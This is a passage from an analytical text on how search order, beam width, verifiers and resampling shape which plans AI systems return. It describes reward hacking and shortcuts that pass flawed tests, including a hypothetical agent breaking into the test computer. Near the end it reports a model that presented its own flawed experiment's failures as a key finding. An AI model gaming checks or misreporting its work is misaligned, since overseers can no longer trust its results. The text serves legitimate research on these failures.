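A language model can also serve as the policy, since it generates text by giving probabilities to possible next words. In a method called Tree of Thoughts, each node is a partial answer, and each branch adds a "thought", a short passage such as one step of an argument. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026) applied Levin tree search to such trees in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*.

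At each expansion, the model writes up to three possible next thoughts and the program removes duplicates. The program then expands the node with the lowest ratio of depth to probability. It stops at the first node where the model announces an answer or, in some tasks, where the text reaches its maximum depth. The search doesn't test whether the answer is right, and a separate checker marks the answers afterwards.

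Pendurkar and Sharon compared Levin tree search with a guided depth-first search on stacking blocks, sorting five numbers and answering logic questions. In most of these tasks, the depth-first search also asked the model to judge each thought, which took an extra query. They used four small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and gave depth-first search enough queries to finish every problem. Across 28 combinations of model and task, Levin tree search scored higher in 21 and tied in seven. The largest gain was on the logic questions with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which got 70.4% right with Levin tree search and 49.0% with depth-first search. On the hardest block problems, the same model got 6.5% right with Levin tree search and none with depth-first search. Several of the ties were at or near zero, where the model was too weak for the order to matter.

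Pendurkar and Sharon blame what they call initial commitment. If the model gives one opening thought a slightly higher probability than the other, such as 51%, depth-first search explores everything below that thought before trying the other. If the search finds a finished answer there, it returns that answer even if it is wrong. Levin tree search switches to the other opening once the paths below the first become deep or improbable enough.

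They also varied the *temperature* that the search used in its ranking, a setting that exaggerates or flattens the differences between probabilities. This comes close to a clean test of order, because the model, the task, the time limit and the method of generating thoughts all stayed the same. On block problems that need four steps, with a 3-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Temperature used for ranking | Behaviour | Correct after 5 seconds | Correct after 20 seconds |
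|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Close to depth-first | 4.5% | about 8.5% |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | In between | 3.5–3.8% | 10.5–12% |
| 2.0 | Close to breadth-first | Lowest of all | about 2.1% |

The best order depended on how much time the search had. All these scores are low. They measure only correct answers, so they don't distinguish a wrong answer that was an honest mistake from one that was a way of avoiding the task.

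The limit on expansions also becomes weaker in this setting because it applies only to the tree the model has written, which has at most three thoughts per node. If the right first move isn't among the first three thoughts, the search can't find any plan that begins with it, however it ranks the others.

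## Beam search and the pull towards short outputs

Levin tree search never throws a node away, so it can always return to a plan that it passed over. In exchange, it may have to store millions of nodes. *Beam search* stores far fewer. It holds a fixed number of plans, the *beam width*, and advances them together:

1. Start with an empty plan.
2. Extend each plan in the beam by one step, in every possible way.
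3. Score the extended plans.
4. Keep the highest-scoring ones, up to the beam width, and discard the rest for good.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a finished plan meets the stopping rule.

The search can't go back to a discarded plan, so the beam width can determine what the agent does. Suppose the hospital robot scores each route by its probability and takes the first route that reaches the laboratory. With a width of 1, the search keeps only the lift, runs into the dead end and returns no plan. With a width of 2, it also keeps the corridor, which is the intended solution, and returns it. With a width of 3, it also keeps the fire door, which reaches the laboratory first, in three steps, so the robot takes it and sets off the alarm.

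Beam search has been especially common in machine translation, where the plan is the translated text. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and finishes with an end marker.

### Why every added token lowers the score

As with the paths in Levin tree search, the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its steps, which here are tokens. Programs usually add the logarithms instead:

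log P(output) = log P(first token) + log P(second token, given the first) + … + log P(end marker, given all the words).

Each probability is below 1, so each logarithm is negative and every added token lowers the total. Compare an empty translation with a good one of ten words, counting each word as one token:

| Output | Probabilities | Total score (natural logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | End marker straight away: 0.0002 | −8.52 |
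| Ten words | Each word: 0.4; then the end marker: 0.9 | 10 × (−0.916) − 0.105 = −9.27 |

The model assigns a probability of only 1 in 5,000 to stopping immediately, yet the empty output is about twice as probable as the ten-word one. This is because the remaining probability is split among the many ways to translate the sentence.

A narrow beam usually hides this. At the first step, the end marker competes with every possible first word, and with a probability of 0.0002 it is unlikely to make the top ten. If the beam is wide enough to keep it, the empty output stays at −8.52 while the good translation's score falls by 0.92 with each word. The translation is still ahead after nine words, at −8.25, but after ten it has fallen to −9.16. If no other candidate scores higher, the search then returns the empty output.

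*Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (Murray and Chiang, 2018) shows this happening with a sentence about British rowers winning Olympic gold. The empty translation scored −10.1, and the correct translation's score had fallen below that by the third step. The empty translation ranked 622nd at the first step, so a beam of 1,000 would have kept it but a beam of 100 would not.

This is a short-plan bias, and it is also related to description length. An efficient code built from the model's probabilities uses about −log₂ P bits for an output of probability P, which is 12.3 bits for the empty output and 13.4 for the ten-word one. The most probable output is therefore the one with the shortest description in a code determined by the model's training.

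### What exact search found

By 2018, translation researchers knew that wider beams often made translations worse. Yang, Huang and Ma (2018), in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, gave two reasons. A wider beam finds the end marker earlier, and shorter finished candidates tend to score higher.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, went further and found the output that the model scored highest. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible 20-token translations than atoms in the observable universe, so no program can list them. But adding a token always lowers a translation's score, so once an unfinished translation scores below the best finished one, the program can safely drop it and everything that begins with it. At each point the program tries the end marker first, which speeds up the search but doesn't change the highest score it finds.

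Stahlberg and Byrne translated 2,169 English sentences into German and measured quality with BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation.

| Search | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the top-scoring output | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam width 1 | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For sentences of more than 40 tokens, the top-scoring output was almost always empty. A beam of 100 took ten times as long as a beam of 10 and still missed the top-scoring output for 53.6% of sentences. Three other translation models had the same fault, though the strongest scored an empty output highest for only 25.8% of sentences.

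The system had translated well because its search was too weak to find the translations it scored highest. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that such systems need "just the right amount of beam search errors", a conclusion they found highly unsatisfactory.

The same thing can happen in any search that prunes by score. Apart from ties, a complete search returns the top-scoring plan whatever order it considers plans in. So as a search widens, its result depends less on that order and more on what the score favours. A developer who has tested a system only with a narrow beam may think the score produced good behaviour that came from the pruning. Giving the system more computing power could then make it behave worse, even with the same model and goal.

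### Is the model at fault?

Murray and Chiang attribute the pull towards short outputs to the way the model builds up its probabilities step by step. The probability it gives to stopping at the first step in effect limits how far the score of a full translation can fall before an empty output scores higher. If the model sets that probability slightly too high, it can't correct the mistake later.

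In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue that even a model that had learned its training data perfectly could rank a bad output as the most probable. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, but some of the training examples contain one of 10 equally common bad outputs instead. A good translation remains the most probable output as long as fewer than a third of the examples are bad. If the task is instead to write an abstract for a scientific paper, with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good answers and again 10 bad ones, the bad share must stay below about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion were bad, the model would rank a bad output first, although random sampling would produce one only about once in a trillion tries.

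Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, also think the mistake is to look for the single most probable output. They sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence at random. For sentences where an empty translation appeared at all, it made up only about 1.2 of the 1,000 samples on average. They suggest choosing the sampled translation that most resembles the others, which would rule out the empty one. With 30 samples per sentence, this method did about as well as beam search overall across six translation directions, but clearly worse on news translation between English and German.

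These explanations differ on whether the model is at fault, but each implies that maximising probability is dangerous. Even when a model's probabilities describe the data accurately, they can be a bad measure of an output's quality.

### Correcting for length

The most common remedy is *length normalisation*, which divides the score by the number of tokens. In the example above, the empty output has one token, the end marker, and keeps its score of −8.52. The ten-word output has eleven tokens and an average of −0.84, so it now ranks higher.

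Stahlberg and Byrne could run this check on roughly half of their test sentences. On those, length normalisation raised exact search from 27.2 BLEU to 36.4 and brought its translations to about the right length. An ordinary beam of 10 without normalisation still scored slightly higher, at 37.0, even though its search was incomplete and used the faulty score.

Averaging also rewards padding a translation with predictable words. In the example, any extra token with a probability above about 0.43 would raise the average. And normalisation can't prevent faults unrelated to length, such as copying the source sentence instead of translating it. Yoshida and colleagues point out that such a copy is about as long as a proper translation.

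Another remedy is to set a minimum length. Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be more than a quarter as long as the source. This ruled out empty outputs, but many translations were then only 0.3 to 0.5 times the source length, close to the minimum, because the bias towards short outputs remained. When they gave exact search the length of the human translation, it beat beam search with a score of 37.9, but a translation system doesn't have that information in practice.

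Murray and Chiang instead added a fixed reward for each word. Without it, widening the beam from 10 to 1,000 cut a Russian–English system from 24.9 BLEU to 3.7 and left 37.3% of its outputs empty, but the reward raised the wide beam's score to 25.7. The right reward depended on the language pair, the amount of training data and the beam width, so changing any of these meant tuning it again. Yang and colleagues trained a small network to predict the right length and gave no reward for words beyond it. Their Chinese–English translation scores kept rising as the beam grew, so wider search helped once the rule for ranking candidates was better. According to *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of ways to generate text from language models, length normalisation doesn't fully prevent the decline at the largest beam widths.

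### Larger language models

Yoshida and colleagues extended exact search to LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose language model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters. The model's most probable response was empty for 70.7% of the 1,000 instructions they gave it. The rate was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA that developers had trained further on full responses to users.

The larger models also had faults that the translation model lacked. LLaMA's most probable response often repeated the prompt, Guanaco's was often part of the prompt, and Alpaca's was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 of the 1,000 prompts. LLaMA gave proper responses mostly to factual questions with a single answer. This fits the argument about shared probability, since such questions don't split the probability among many good responses.

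These models are small by current standards, and Yoshida and colleagues couldn't run exact search on the largest models available at the time. Most language models generate text by sampling, so their users rarely see the most probable response.

When Yoshida and colleagues fixed translations at specific lengths of up to 12 tokens, the top-scoring outputs were nearly always fluent, as long as the length allowed a complete sentence. For LLaMA-7B, they improved the scoring in a beam search of width 5 by using a classifier that predicted whether a response would turn out well. Human raters preferred the classifier-guided responses 55% of the time and the ordinary beam's responses 30.5% of the time.

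### Letting a verifier score the steps

In more recent work on mathematical reasoning, each step of the beam search is a whole line of argument, scored by a *verifier*, a second model that has learned to judge unfinished solutions. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, tested this on 500 competition problems. With a budget of 16, for example, the program samples 16 first steps, keeps the four that the verifier scores highest, and samples four continuations of each. It continues for up to 40 rounds, then picks a final answer by a vote weighted by the verifier's scores.

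Beam search did better on small budgets than sampling complete solutions independently and letting the same verifier choose. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up doing worse. On the two easiest of five difficulty levels, more search made its answers worse. Beam search helped consistently on the next two levels, and no method made much progress on the hardest problems.

Some of the solutions that Snell and colleagues found after heavy search were only one or two steps long. Others ended in repetitive steps that added almost nothing. The method used the verifier's score for the last step as the score for the whole solution, so it had no running total to penalise length. Both faults probably came from what the verifier had learned to score highly. Snell and colleagues give examples but don't count how often each fault occurred.

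*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) measures how the advantage disappears. It tests two 7-billion-parameter models and counts a problem as solved if at least one finished solution is right. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between verifier-guided beam search and independent sampling for one of the models. The outcome verifier estimates whether a partial solution will lead to the right answer, and the step verifier judges whether each step is correct.

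| Problem level | Outcome verifier, 1 solution | Outcome verifier, 32 solutions | Step verifier, 1 solution | Step verifier, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

Yu and colleagues suspect that noisy training labels contributed to the step verifier's weaker results. To find where the search with the outcome verifier went wrong, they completed each partial solution several times and checked whether any completion was correct. In 77% to 89% of failures, the search had produced at least one partial solution that could still succeed, but then discarded all such solutions. Choosing candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, made the selection more accurate in every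 setting they tried.

The large losses on hard problems seem to contradict Snell and colleagues, who found beam search most useful on fairly hard ones, but the two studies measured different things. Snell and colleagues graded one final answer, while Yu and colleagues gave credit if any of 32 solutions was correct. The second measure rewards variety, so a beam that fills up with versions of the same mistake scores badly on it.

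### Random errors and consistent ones

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, offer a formula for how wide a search should be. Suppose that one of n candidates is right, that its true quality exceeds the others' by Δ, and that the verifier adds a random error of typical size σ to every score. The best score among the wrong candidates then comes out too high by roughly

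σ √(2 ln(n − 1)),

because the search picks out whichever wrong candidate was luckiest. This bonus exceeds Δ once n is greater than 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²). If the gap is twice the typical error, that happens at about 8 candidates. If it is three times the error, it happens at about 91, so a modest improvement in the verifier allows a much wider search.

Beyond that point, some wrong candidate will usually outscore the right one. But in this model, the right candidate still has a better chance of getting the top score than any particular wrong one, so choosing by score is better than choosing at random. Random error can explain why the benefit of search fades, but search probably does worse than no search only if the verifier's errors consistently favour wrong steps.

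Dalal and colleagues found such declines when they scored steps by the model's own average confidence per token, which is length-normalised probability again. Widening the beam from 1 to 4 lowered Llama's accuracy from 59.7% to 54.3% and Mistral's from 42.4% to 38.5%. With a trained verifier, the same change raised Llama's accuracy from 59.2% to 65.4% and Mistral's from 42.3% to 51.2%. They tested no beam wider than 4, so the results don't show where the trained verifier would start to fail.

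Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, found a consistent error of this kind. A verifier that checks steps one at a time can give a high score to a step that restates the problem, because the step is correct even though it makes no progress. Beam search with such a verifier raised a small model's accuracy from 70.6% to 77.4% on competition mathematics, which was the source of the verifier's training data, but lowered it from 56.0% to 44.8% on science questions. Averaged over five sets of questions, beam search did slightly worse than taking the model's first attempt.

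Fadeeva and colleagues added a second score for whether a partial solution was likely to lead to the right answer, and accepted steps at random with probabilities that depended on both scores. Their method averaged 63.1%, against 60.8% for the best version of beam search. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) also reports that verifiers become less reliable deeper into a solution, and that searching with them took more computation than choosing among complete solutions but gave no better results.

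### Going back a step

Small errors can also add up over a long output. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with texts made of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, where a text passes if it contains no *c*. The model proposes all three letters equally often. A perfect verifier would give *a* and *b* the same score, but the verifier in the example overrates every partial text that ends in *a* by a small fraction.

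Suppose the fraction is 10%, and the program picks each letter with a probability proportional to the verifier's score. It then picks the letter a about 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 100 letters, the text made up entirely of a's becomes about 105 times as likely as it should be. Every text the program produces still passes, so a log of test results would not show this shift.

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy is to let the search go backwards. At each point, the program may add a step or erase the last one, with probabilities that depend on the model and the verifier. The verifier can therefore still be useful if it detects a bad step only after the program has taken it. They prove that the errors no longer build up if the verifier's scores are always within a fixed factor of the true values and the program can apply the real test to finished outputs. The program then produces outputs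 in almost exactly the same proportions as if it sampled from the model and kept only the outputs that pass.

The guarantee requires a number of moves that grows at least with the square of the output's length, so an output of 1,000 steps could need a million moves or more. In a trial where a small model wrote tests for Python code, backtracking reduced the error in the distribution of output lengths from 92.2 to 69.8, but made little difference to the variety of the tests or the types of data in them.

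Backtracking corrects for the verifier's mistakes during the search, but not for flaws in the final test. If 60% of the passing outputs that the model would write unaided were shortcuts, a search with this guarantee would return a shortcut about 60% of the time.

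## Sampling plans until one passes

A program can have a language model write complete plans one after another, test each one, and carry out the first that passes. Researchers call this *resampling*. It can produce the same proportions without backtracking or a verifier for unfinished plans. The program is a satisficer that considers plans in the order the model writes them.

That order is random and depends on the model's *proposal distribution*, which is how likely the model is to generate each candidate plan. A plan with a probability of 0.2 has a one in five chance of coming up on any draw. Probable plans therefore tend to come early, but two runs of the same program can test plans in different orders and carry out different plans. A plan that has already failed can also come up again, which wastes a test.

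Users can change how likely the model is to write each plan by adjusting the temperature. Pendurkar and Sharon used temperature only to rank thoughts that the model had already written, but in ordinary sampling it changes what the model writes. At temperature T, each possible next token gets a probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is its probability at a temperature of 1.

Suppose a school asks a model for a timetable, and its test again ignores lunch. At a temperature of 1, the model starts from a blank grid 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time, it copies last year's timetable, which passes the test but has no lunch breaks. At a temperature of 2, the model would copy about 9% of the time, and at 0.5 about once in 10,000 draws. Lowering the temperature makes copying rarer here only because copying was already the less likely start. If copying were the more likely start, a low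 temperature would make the model copy almost every time. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so every draw gives the same plan, and drawing again after that plan fails doesn't help.

### The chance that the first pass is a shortcut

Say that each draw gives a shortcut with probability s and an intended solution with probability g. Otherwise it gives a plan that fails the test. For the search to end with a shortcut on draw k, the first k − 1 draws must fail and draw k must be a shortcut. The probability of this is (1 − s − g)^(k−1) × s. Adding up these probabilities for every k gives

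s × [1 + (1 − s − g) + (1 − s − g)² + …] = s / (s + g).

Failed draws make the search longer but don't affect which kind of plan ends it. The search takes 1/(s + g) draws on average.

At a small school, 30% of the model's drafts pass the test and include lunch. At a large school that shares teachers with two other sites, only one draft in 1,000 does both. Copying last year's timetable is equally easy at the two schools, so s is 0.01 for each.

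| | Small school (g = 0.30) | Large school (g = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first pass is a shortcut | 3.2% | 90.9% |
| Average wait for the first pass | 3.2 draws | 91 draws |
| Average wait for a shortcut, if the model kept drawing | 100 draws | 100 draws |
| Average wait for an intended solution, if the model kept drawing | 3.3 draws | 1,000 draws |

The intended solution has moved back in the order, while the shortcut takes 100 draws on average at both schools. A model can therefore go from rarely returning shortcuts to nearly always returning them without becoming more likely to write one on any given draw.

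*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), which concerns training models on mathematical problems, derives the same result from Bayes' theorem. If a model solves a problem with probability α, and the test passes a wrong solution with probability ε, then wrong solutions make up

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε)

of all passes. Here α plays the part of g, and (1 − α)ε the part of s. The share of wrong solutions rises as α falls, and the number of draws doesn't appear in the formula.

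A limit on the number of draws still helps, because it lets the program stop without returning a plan. With a limit of ten, the program at the large school would return nothing about 89.5% of the time, a shortcut 9.5% of the time and an intended solution 1% of the time. Shortcuts still make up ten in every eleven plans that pass, but the school usually finds out that it has no timetable. With a limit of 1,000, the program would almost always return something, and about 91% of the time that would be the shortcut, last year's timetable.

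### When the odds change

The formula assumes that the draws are independent and that s and g stay the same between draws. The comparison between the schools also assumes that s is the same for easy and hard tasks.

If a harder task made shortcuts and intended solutions rarer by the same factor, the large school's figure would also be 3.2%, and the agent would just sample more plans before one passed. So difficulty favours shortcuts only when it makes intended solutions rarer by a larger factor. That is plausible for copying last year's timetable, which takes no more skill at a large school, but less plausible for a shortcut such as breaking into the computer that runs the test, which may be harder than writing the timetable. We would have to measure real agents to find out which kind of shortcut is more common.

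If a program records its failed plans and never retries them, its samples are no longer independent, but this alone doesn't change the result. Ruling out a failed plan raises s and g by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

The problem is worse if failure makes shortcuts more likely. Suppose an agent at the large school sees the results of its earlier tests. It never considers copying in its first 20 draws, so s is 0 and a developer who checked only those draws would see no shortcuts. After 20 failures, s rises to 0.05. The agent has only a 2% chance of finding an intended solution in the first 20 draws, and overall it returns a shortcut 96% of the time.

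Draws can also share a mistake. Suppose the small school's program first writes a summary of the task and bases every draw on it. Half of the summaries leave out lunch, so g is 0 for the whole run. The other half are accurate, and g is 0.30. With the average g of 0.15, the formula gives a 6% chance that the passing plan is a shortcut. But every pass in a run with a bad summary is a shortcut, so the true chance is about 52%. To avoid this error, a developer has to estimate the chance separately for each kind of run and then average the results.

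Training also changes s and g. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model trained against a faulty test passed it increasingly often, while the share of hacks also rose. But a flaw in the test matters only if the model can find it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes one flaw that cut a model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6% during training, and another that the model never learned to exploit because it worked only half the time.

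### Measurements with imperfect tests

In 2024, many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones by trying again until an answer passed a test. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined this idea in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. They accepted a program if it passed the exercise's own unit tests, which run the program on sample inputs. They then used a much larger set of hidden tests to check whether the accepted programs were right. They collected at least 200 programs per exercise from each model on HumanEval, and 50 on MBPP.

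The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Resampling can't reduce this share, which limits the accuracy a model can reach this way. If a weak model's passing programs are right less often than a strong model's first attempts, the weak model can't catch up, however many programs it samples. This was true of several of the models when compared with GPT-4o, a leading model at the time.

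Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of passing programs that were wrong grew with the number of draws. This happens even though each draw is independent, because models solve the easy exercises within a few draws, and a passing program is more likely to be wrong on the hard ones that remain.

Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, makes the effect easy to calculate. In it, 58% of exercises are easy, and each draw is right with probability 0.87. The other 42% are hard, and each draw is right with probability 0.13. The tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. By the formula, 3.6% of passes are wrong on easy exercises and 63% on hard ones. For the two kinds together, the results depend on when the first pass comes:

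| Draw that gives the first pass | Chance, before that draw, that the exercise is hard | Share of these passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 58% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 62% |

A plan that passes on the fourth draw therefore deserves much more suspicion than one that passes on the first, even with the same model and test. Logging the number of draws would help a reviewer decide which passes to check.

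The best limit on draws depends on how the harm from a wrong program compares with the benefit from a right one. With the values above, and if computing is free, the best limit is three draws when the harm is 0.7 times the benefit, two when they are equal, and one when the harm is twice the benefit. When the harm is ten times the benefit, it is best not to use the model at all. In the real HumanEval data, with harm at four times the benefit, the best limit was five draws or fewer for all four of the Llama and Code Llama models that Stroebl and colleagues compared.

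The share of wrong programs rose steeply with more draws for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. Exercises with poor tests also accounted for much of the problem. Fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct on 70 of 150 HumanEval exercises and 128 of 321 MBPP exercises.

Stroebl and colleagues read ten of the wrong programs and found ordinary bugs. One was meant to return the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this because they used only whole numbers. Another program failed on an empty list, and a third was too slow on large inputs. These programs count as shortcuts, but nothing suggests that the models were trying to fool the tests. The value of s measured here is therefore for accidental shortcuts, and it could be much higher for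 an agent that looked for holes in the tests.

HumanEval and MBPP are easy for current models, which raises g and makes wrong passes rarer. Harder tasks have faulty tests as well. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) cites Rajan's 2026 finding that for 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of bugs from real software projects, the tests accept at least one incorrect patch. The share of accepted patches that are wrong could be much lower or higher than 28.5%, since it also depends on how often models write such patches.

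Testing can still be very worthwhile. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, methods that check solutions do better than methods that only train a model to imitate good ones, and that the lead widens as the model gets more tokens. One condition is that the model already produces varied solutions, with a reasonable chance of one that beats its average. Their experiments on mathematical problems, with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, supported this result. The proof concerns checks that reward correct solutions, which here means that s is close to zero, so it doesn't conflict with the ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues found.

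### Stopping at the first pass or keeping the best of N

In *best-of-N sampling*, a program draws N plans, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score, instead of stopping at the first one that passes. If the score is only pass or fail and the program keeps the first passing plan, the result is the same as for a satisficer with a limit of N draws. A more detailed score can help or hurt, depending on which kind of passing plan scores highest.

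Suppose each school draws 100 timetables and scores those that pass. If the score rewards breaks for teachers, every intended solution beats last year's timetable. The program then returns a shortcut only if it has drawn at least one shortcut and no intended solution, which has probability (1 − g)^N − (1 − s − g)^N. If the score instead rewards an early end to the school day, a timetable without lunch easily scores well. The program then returns a shortcut whenever it has drawn one, which has probability 1 − (1 − s)^N.

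| Chance of returning a shortcut | Small school | Large school |
|---|---|---|
| First pass, with a limit of 100 draws | 3% | 61% |
| Best of 100, score rewards breaks | Almost 0% | 57% |
| Best of 100, score rewards an early finish | 63% | 63% |

At the small school, with the same model and test, a shortcut is about 20 times as likely when the program uses the early-finish score as when it stops at the first plan that passes. Stopping at the first pass protected the school because the program rarely got as far as the shortcut. At the large school, even a score that always prefers the intended solution barely helps, because in 90% of cases the 100 draws don't include one.

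In practice, some wrong plans score higher than some right ones. As N grows, only the very highest scores matter. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest results in big samples, to work out when a larger N keeps improving accuracy and when it leads to reward hacking. On the datasets where reward hacking occurs, a method based on this analysis beat standard best-of-N with far fewer samples.

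*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examined robot-control models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. A program sampled up to 75 possible actions and chose the one with the highest reward predicted by an imperfect verifier. In one group of safety tasks, the verifier overestimated how strongly the robot would respond to commands. Safe completion fell from 82% with 30 samples to 70% with 75, while violations of the safety rules rose from 10% to 18%. In a task where the robot had to place a frying pan, increasing the number of samples from 5 to 75 raised the predicted reward from 0.12 to 0.20, but the true reward of the chosen actions fell from slightly above zero to slightly below it.

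The researchers picked these examples because they showed the effect most clearly. Across all 60 cases, going from 1 draw to 75 with the imperfect verifiers still raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% and cut violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. With a perfect verifier, safe completion reached 49.8% and violations fell to 4.5%. On average, the faulty scores eliminated about half of the possible gain in completion and most of the possible gain in safety, but they did real damage only in some tasks.

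### Settling early within one run

An agent that searches for documents or edits software usually draws its plan one step at a time, with all the earlier steps and their results in view. An early choice, such as which document to trust, can therefore settle most of the plan before any test. If that choice is wrong, g may be close to zero for the rest of the run, as with the bad summary at the small school.

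Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of settling inside a model. They ran an agent built on Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 questions, which it answered by searching for documents. For each question, they compared the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, at the fourth step of the ten runs. When these states were more alike, the runs tended to vary less in length, with a correlation of −0.35.

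Much of this link came from overlap in the retrieved text. Runs that had retrieved the same text tended to have similar states and similar lengths, and once Mehta and Datta accounted for this overlap, no significant link remained. The correlation was also much weaker on the hard questions (−0.02) than on the easy ones (−0.57), so the measure didn't work where a warning would be most useful.

Settling also didn't indicate that an answer was correct. The average similarity was 0.903 on questions that the agent usually got right and 0.932 on questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference small enough to be due to chance. However, some of the answers graded as wrong may have been right. This grading marked the answers to 23 of the 100 questions wrong in all ten runs, but with more lenient text matching, the standard agent got 92% of its answers right.

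An experiment with prompts gives better evidence because it uses the lenient grading. Mehta and Datta told the agent at the third step to commit to a strategy. This reduced the variation in run length by 28% compared with neutral filler text of the same length, but accuracy hardly changed, at 90.8% against 90.2%. The reduction was only 15% compared with the standard agent, and could have been chance. Mehta and Datta advise against using the prompt in general, because it can reinforce a wrong reading of the question. They found no run in which the agent rejected evidence that should have changed its course, so the experiments show that agents settle early, but not that they settle too early.

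Agreement between resampled runs is therefore weak evidence that a plan is good. Ten runs may reach the same answer because they all started from the same misleading document, and an eleventh run would then probably add nothing.

Designers can partly choose how much an agent commits to before it acts. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares two styles of planning in a game where an agent has to fetch a coin from one of nine rooms without knowing how the rooms connect. An aggressive agent guesses the missing connections, plans the whole route and replans only when a move fails. A conservative agent relies on connections it has seen and plans as far as an unexplored room.

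Across three models, aggressive and conservative agents succeeded about equally often, but aggressive agents had many more failed attempts. When they received hints, such as that one room lies west of another 83% of the time, aggressive agents needed about 40% fewer calls to the model than conservative agents. Without hints, the reduction was modest.

Some of the aggressive agents translated the task into a formal planning language and had an ordinary planner find the route. These agents wrote the hints almost as if they were facts, especially the more probable ones. An agent that does this puts every plan that fits the most likely map ahead of all the others. Huang and colleagues tested only accurate hints. Misleading hints would send such an agent to the wrong plans first.

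Huang and colleagues also tried agents that start aggressively and turn conservative after a set number of failures. When the model planned the route itself, the switch reduced failed attempts and kept the number of calls close to that of the aggressive agents. Some of the agents that used the formal language did worse, partly because they lost track of which room they were in.

Holding the coin is the whole goal of the coin game, so there are no shortcuts. The order of the agent's guesses affected how much effort it took to succeed, not what the agent achieved. Outside a simulator, a failed attempt can itself do harm. Huang and colleagues recommend aggressive planning for tasks like browsing a familiar website, where the agent can undo a wrong click, and conservative planning for tasks like running a laboratory procedure.

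Success in real work is harder to judge than success in the coin game. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six models that attempted tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a group that studies progress in AI. None of the models met the standard the group expects of its employees.

Work of this kind rarely comes with a test suite, so the agent has to decide when it has finished. If it accepts any experiment that runs to the end and produces a result, its first attempt will nearly always pass. A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described how GPT-6 Astra accepted its own flawed pilot experiment on other models. It set the models' token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Rerunning a few of the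 empty cases with a larger budget would have exposed the mistake.

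## Automatic program repair: the first passing patch, measured

Most software comes with tests, and researchers have long built programs that use them to repair faulty code. This work offers unusually direct evidence about proposal order, because researchers can count the patches that pass the tests, separate the shortcuts from the intended fixes, and see which kind a search reaches first.

The usual method is *generate-and-validate repair*. The user supplies a faulty program and a suite of tests, at least one of which the program fails. The repair system then takes these steps:

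1. It runs the tests and ranks the program's statements by how suspicious they are. Statements that run during failing tests but not during passing ones come near the top.
2. It generates patches, which are small edits to the most suspicious statements.
3. It puts the patches in order and runs the test suite on each patched program in turn.
4. It returns the first patch that passes every test.

The system is a satisficer, and the plans it considers are patches. Repair researchers call any patch that passes the tests "plausible", whether it is an intended solution or a shortcut.

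Suppose a museum's ticket program charges £10, or half price for visitors under 16, and crashes when a visitor leaves the age box blank. The crash happens at the line that applies the discount. The museum has two tests: a blank form should cost £10, and so should a form from a 40-year-old. At least three patches pass both tests:

- Run the discount line only if the age box isn't blank. This is the intended solution.
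- Delete the discount line. Children now pay full price.
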